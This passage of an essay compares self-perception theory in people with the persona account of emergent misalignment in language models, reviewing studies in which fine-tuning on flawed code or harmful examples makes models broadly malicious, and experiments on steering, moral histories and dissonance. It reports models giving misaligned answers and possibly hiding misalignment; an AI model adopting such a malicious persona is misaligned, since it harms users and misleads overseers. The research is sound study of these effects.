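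Evidence about the source of the training text also fits both interpretations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) reports that strengthening individual persona features made aligned models misaligned, at rates of up to 62 percent. Yet fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps this is because a chat answer is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a document is evidence about its author, or perhaps the questions and answers looked more like the test.

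Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior personas can explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. It was writing the user's words, so a model that only simulated each speaker should have written the two results about equally often, as the version without post-training usually did. Post-training had therefore affected more than the Assistant's own lines.

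The most recent work has not settled the dispute. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that training models to contradict their own beliefs can cause misalignment, and builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to math problems makes models more inclined toward evil. It also describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models become broadly misaligned because training reaches a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. This explanation and the persona account could both be true, since an existing character might make the broad solution easy to reach.

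*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), also from November, says the cause is still disputed. The competing explanations involve personas, the intent or context that the data imply, and the training process. Researchers have tested these explanations with different models, data and methods, so their results can't be compared directly. The paper proposes a common benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior and pairs every harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. The pairing seems necessary because, in the results on blurred characters, harmless training alone produced much of the change.

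## Comparing human self-concept change with a model's change of persona

Self-perception theory and the persona account of emergent misalignment share almost the same three premises: an act is evidence about the actor's character, that character covers many kinds of behavior, and later acts follow from it. People who give to charity conclude that they are generous and give again. A model that learns to write code with hidden flaws comes to play a malicious assistant, and so gives malicious advice as well.

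Self-perception theory describes people who act and then draw a conclusion about themselves from what they did, whereas in fine-tuning the assistant has usually done nothing. Researchers choose the replies and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. In people, even a repeat of the same act needs explaining. In a model, training teaches the narrow behavior directly, so an inference about character is needed only to explain why that behavior spreads to others.

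### Is an act evidence about the actor?

For people, a single act seems to be weak evidence about their own character, since recalling a good or bad deed barely changed students' moral self-image. This is unsurprising if people already know a lot about themselves. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which is about how digital avatars influence their users, psychologists came to accept that self-perception theory applies best when people's inner states are vague. Someone who remembers decades of being fairly honest has little reason to see themselves differently after one lie.

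Marks and colleagues treat each reply a model is trained on as evidence of what sort of character would give it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea without training. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about investing or extreme sports into a model's prompt, then asked it 64 questions, many unrelated to the advice. In one condition the advice appeared as example answers for the assistant to continue from, and in another as documents to consult. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with the example answers than with the documents, which produced almost none.

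This looks like support for the premise, since giving bad advice, unlike reading it, is evidence of the adviser's character, but a further test weakens that interpretation. The researchers placed the same harmful answers in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier replies. Unless told to continue in the same manner, Gemini and a second model, Grok 4.1, gave misaligned answers less than 5 percent of the time. If the models inferred their character from their own earlier replies, they should have changed much more.

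With the instruction, Gemini's misaligned answers rose by roughly 45 points, whether the harmful answers had come from the assistant or from a software tool. Grok gave misaligned answers 19 to 35 percent of the time after its own harmful replies but less than 2 percent after the tool's, so authorship mattered for Grok but not for Gemini. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain much of this. They also found no difference between example answers and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

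Other evidence suggests that attributing an act to a model has some effect on its later behavior. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models stuck to an earlier moral verdict more often when the prompt attributed it to the model itself than when it attributed it to another AI. The word "your" was enough to do this. The gap was 5 to 27 percentage points in five newer models, compared with 31 to 74 in older ones.

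### How broad is the inferred character?

The evidence for breadth is much better for models than for people. When Liu and colleagues removed every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime, Gemini still gave misaligned answers to 29 percent of the remaining questions after the financial examples, compared with 1 percent after the documents. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to "evil" and breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. If a model represents these things together, evidence for one may strengthen the others, which could explain the breadth.

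People's views of themselves don't seem to work this way, at least after one act or a brief campaign. In Singapore, for example, using less shower water didn't lead students to use less air conditioning.

Perhaps characters in text are more uniform than people are. A villain in a story tends to behave badly in most scenes, while a real person who cheats on taxes may be a devoted parent. A model that learned from stories could then link bad traits more tightly than people do in their own self-concepts. Researchers could test this by comparing how strongly traits go together in fiction, in real people and in a model's predictions.

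### Do later acts follow from the character?

There is little evidence that changing people's self-concept changes their behavior. Moral identity predicts behavior only modestly, and asking adults to "be a voter" had almost no effect on turnout in large replications. Researchers also can't directly set a person's self-concept and measure how their behavior changes.

Researchers can intervene directly in a model. Adding OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature to GPT-4o made it misaligned. Chen and colleagues found that the same directions were involved whether a trait came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training selects a character much as a prompt does.

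A verbal description can also change how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of doing so. These results support the idea that a change in a model's character can change its conduct, but they don't show whether a change of character explains most of emergent misalignment.

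### When something else explains the act

The human and model accounts are most alike in implying that an act reveals little about character when it has an outside explanation, such as payment or orders for a person, or a legitimate request for a model.

The evidence for the human side of this comparison is weak, because having a choice made no difference to students' opinions in the large induced-compliance replication. The evidence for the model side is stronger. In the original experiment on insecure code, training on such code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting it. However, a smaller model didn't show the same pattern, and such requests may only hide the misalignment.

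The outside reason also affects the act differently in the two cases. A student who lies for $20 is still lying, and the money only makes the lie less revealing of the student's character. An assistant that writes flawed code at a teacher's request is being helpful, so the request removes evidence of malice and adds evidence of helpfulness. A closer match to payment or orders would be training examples in which the assistant does real harm because a user threatens or bribes it.

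In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested the role of choice more directly. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated topic, and then rate Putin's leadership. In half of the 900 conversations, they gave the model no choice of essay. In the rest, they told it that it could choose freely but one kind would be more useful to them. Before the ratings, they told it to ignore the essay and give its true opinion.

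Compared with the unrelated essay, writing in favor of Putin raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations without a choice and 1.24 with one. Writing against him lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. The shifts without a choice were about three-quarters as large as those with one. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the larger shifts with a choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

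Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first of the two experiments, in which GPT-4o always had a nominal choice, and found that its ratings shifted even when the user supplied the essay. The model didn't need to infer anything from its own act, because any essay in the conversation could influence its later output. This is a good explanation of most of the effect, but it doesn't explain the extra shift after a choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test. They do point out that small changes in wording often have large effects on models. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offered new data against the critique.

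GPT-4o fits the classic theory better than the students in the large replication did. Its training text almost certainly included many accounts of dissonance experiments in which choice matters, so it may have reproduced what psychologists have written about people. If so, its behavior is little evidence of whether models and people share a process.

### Wanting to be good, and being seen to be good

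People often care what their acts reveal about them. For balancing like that in Maria's example to occur, a person must both be able to draw conclusions about themselves from their acts and care what those conclusions are.

The persona account includes no such preference, so it predicts only consistency. A model could still imitate balancing, because many people in its training text excuse a lapse by citing their good deeds. It would then be predicting what such a person does next, with no self-image of its own to restore.

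People also have audiences who remember their past behavior, which matters if the reputation theory of licensing is right. A prompt can mention an audience, but an assistant ordinarily carries no reputation from one conversation to the next unless developers give it a record of earlier conversations.

### One act and thousands of examples

The number of acts may matter even more. Suppose an assistant has a 1 percent probability of being malicious, and a malicious character is 1.05 times as likely as an honest one to produce each bad example. One example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious, initially 1 to 99, by 1.05. This raises the probability to about 1.05 percent, a change too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

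If the examples are independent, n of them multiply the odds by 1.05 to the power n. The probability passes 50 percent after 95 examples, when this factor first exceeds 99. After 200 examples, the probability is over 99 percent.

This is an idealization and doesn't describe how training works. Thousands of samples of flawed code resemble one another, so each new one should reveal less than the last. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured something similar in prompts. They gave a small Llama model up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and recorded how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. A simple formula fitted the results well:

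log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, γ is the weight of the first example and α measures how quickly later examples lose weight. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the calculation above. The researchers found that later examples counted for less. With an invented α of 0.5 and the same γ, passing even odds would take about 8,900 examples, compared with 95 when α is zero.

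The finding that one lie barely changes people is compatible with the finding that 6,000 examples change a model. A fairer human comparison would be someone who lies at work every day for years, although habituation could also explain a change in that person's behavior.

### Giving a model a moral history

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the human design, a test called MoralLedger. The model plays a person such as Alex, reads about something Alex did last week, and then makes an unrelated choice. The test uses 360 of these short histories, divided equally among good, neutral and bad ones. In one example of the choice, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all of it, half or none.

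La Cava and Tagarelli tested eight open-weight models on 120 pairings of histories and choices. They measured the probability each model gave the most moral option, and rotated the answer labels so that a preference for a letter wouldn't affect the result. The table shows the change in this probability, in percentage points, compared with a neutral history, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model | After a good history | After a bad history |
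|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 (2.6 to 17.8) | −5.6 (−13.8 to 1.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 (0.9 to 7.6) | −1.0 (−4.0 to 1.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 (−2.0 to 10.1) | −0.5 (−7.0 to 5.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 (1.2 to 5.7) | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.1) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 (0.1 to 6.6) | −2.2 (−6.2 to 2.0) |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) | +0.9 (−0.1 to 2.0) |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.4) | −1.5 (−3.3 to 0.0) |
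| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.6) | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.5) |

The good histories produced positive consistency, and this effect was reliable in five models. No model showed licensing. After bad histories, six models shifted toward negative consistency, but none of these changes was reliable. La Cava and Tagarelli describe Ministral's small increase after bad histories as similar to compensation, although its interval includes zero. Ministral and Qwen showed further hints of compensation when the prompt contained several bad histories.

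The effect depended only partly on the character the model was playing. When someone other than Alex did the good deed, the effect shrank reliably in four models, but more than half of it (measured in log odds) remained in Gemma 2 9B. Pleasant events with no moral content also made the moral option more likely in three models. Some of the apparent consistency may therefore come from any good news in the prompt, much as GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted after an essay that someone else had written.

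La Cava and Tagarelli also found the direction in each model's activations that separated good histories from neutral ones. Adding it to the activations for a prompt with a neutral history raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16. In OLMo 2 7B, this direction distinguished good histories from neutral ones in 75 percent of pairs, yet the good histories themselves had no reliable effect on the model's choices. So a model can represent what Alex has done without its choices changing, just as people can feel slightly more moral without behaving any better.

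The experiment has the neutral control that many human studies lacked, but the models only read a sentence about Alex and then made a hypothetical choice, without first doing anything good or bad themselves. The closest human experiments are those with imagined acts. The models are also small and far behind current ones, and their results varied too much from model to model to be a good guide to what a larger model would do.

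### What the comparison can't reveal about people

If models did show licensing, that wouldn't be good evidence that people do. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical various acts were, from −4 to +4. On 30 scenarios from earlier studies, people and models agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that greatly altered the meaning. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

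People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, the rewording shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The ratings of two Llama-based models, one trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, shifted by about 1.2 points. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But the study shows that a model can match people on familiar material and fail on a small variation, which is a reason for caution about GPT-4o's performance in a famous experiment.

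The reverse inference is also weak. Even if a well-run experiment found that people who tell one lie are more likely to tell another, it wouldn't show which learning rule their brains had used. They might have revised their view of themselves, but they might also have formed a habit, felt less guilt the second time or noticed that nobody checked.

Maria's example shows why one act can't settle this. Her costly good deed raised her chance of doing another from 0.35 to 0.53 because she became more confident that she was caring. Someone who never thinks about character would show the same rise from 0.35 to 0.53 if doing any act moved their chance of repeating it a little over a quarter of the way toward certainty.

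Maria and the other person would begin to differ after a second deed. Maria's chance would rise only to 0.59, because even people who are certainly caring do such deeds 60 percent of the time. The other person's chance would rise to about 0.66 and keep rising. They would also differ if they were paid, since Maria would learn nothing from a deed that everyone does for the money, while the other person's habit would grow as usual.

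Experiments like these could show whether people behave as if they were drawing conclusions about themselves, but not how their brains do it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical mechanism that carries it out. Bigelow and colleagues found that adding examples to a prompt and altering a model's activations both shifted its answers in ways a single formula could predict. Fine-tuning can produce similar shifts by changing the weights. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which of these had happened. Researchers can inspect every number inside a model, but with people they usually have only the behavior.
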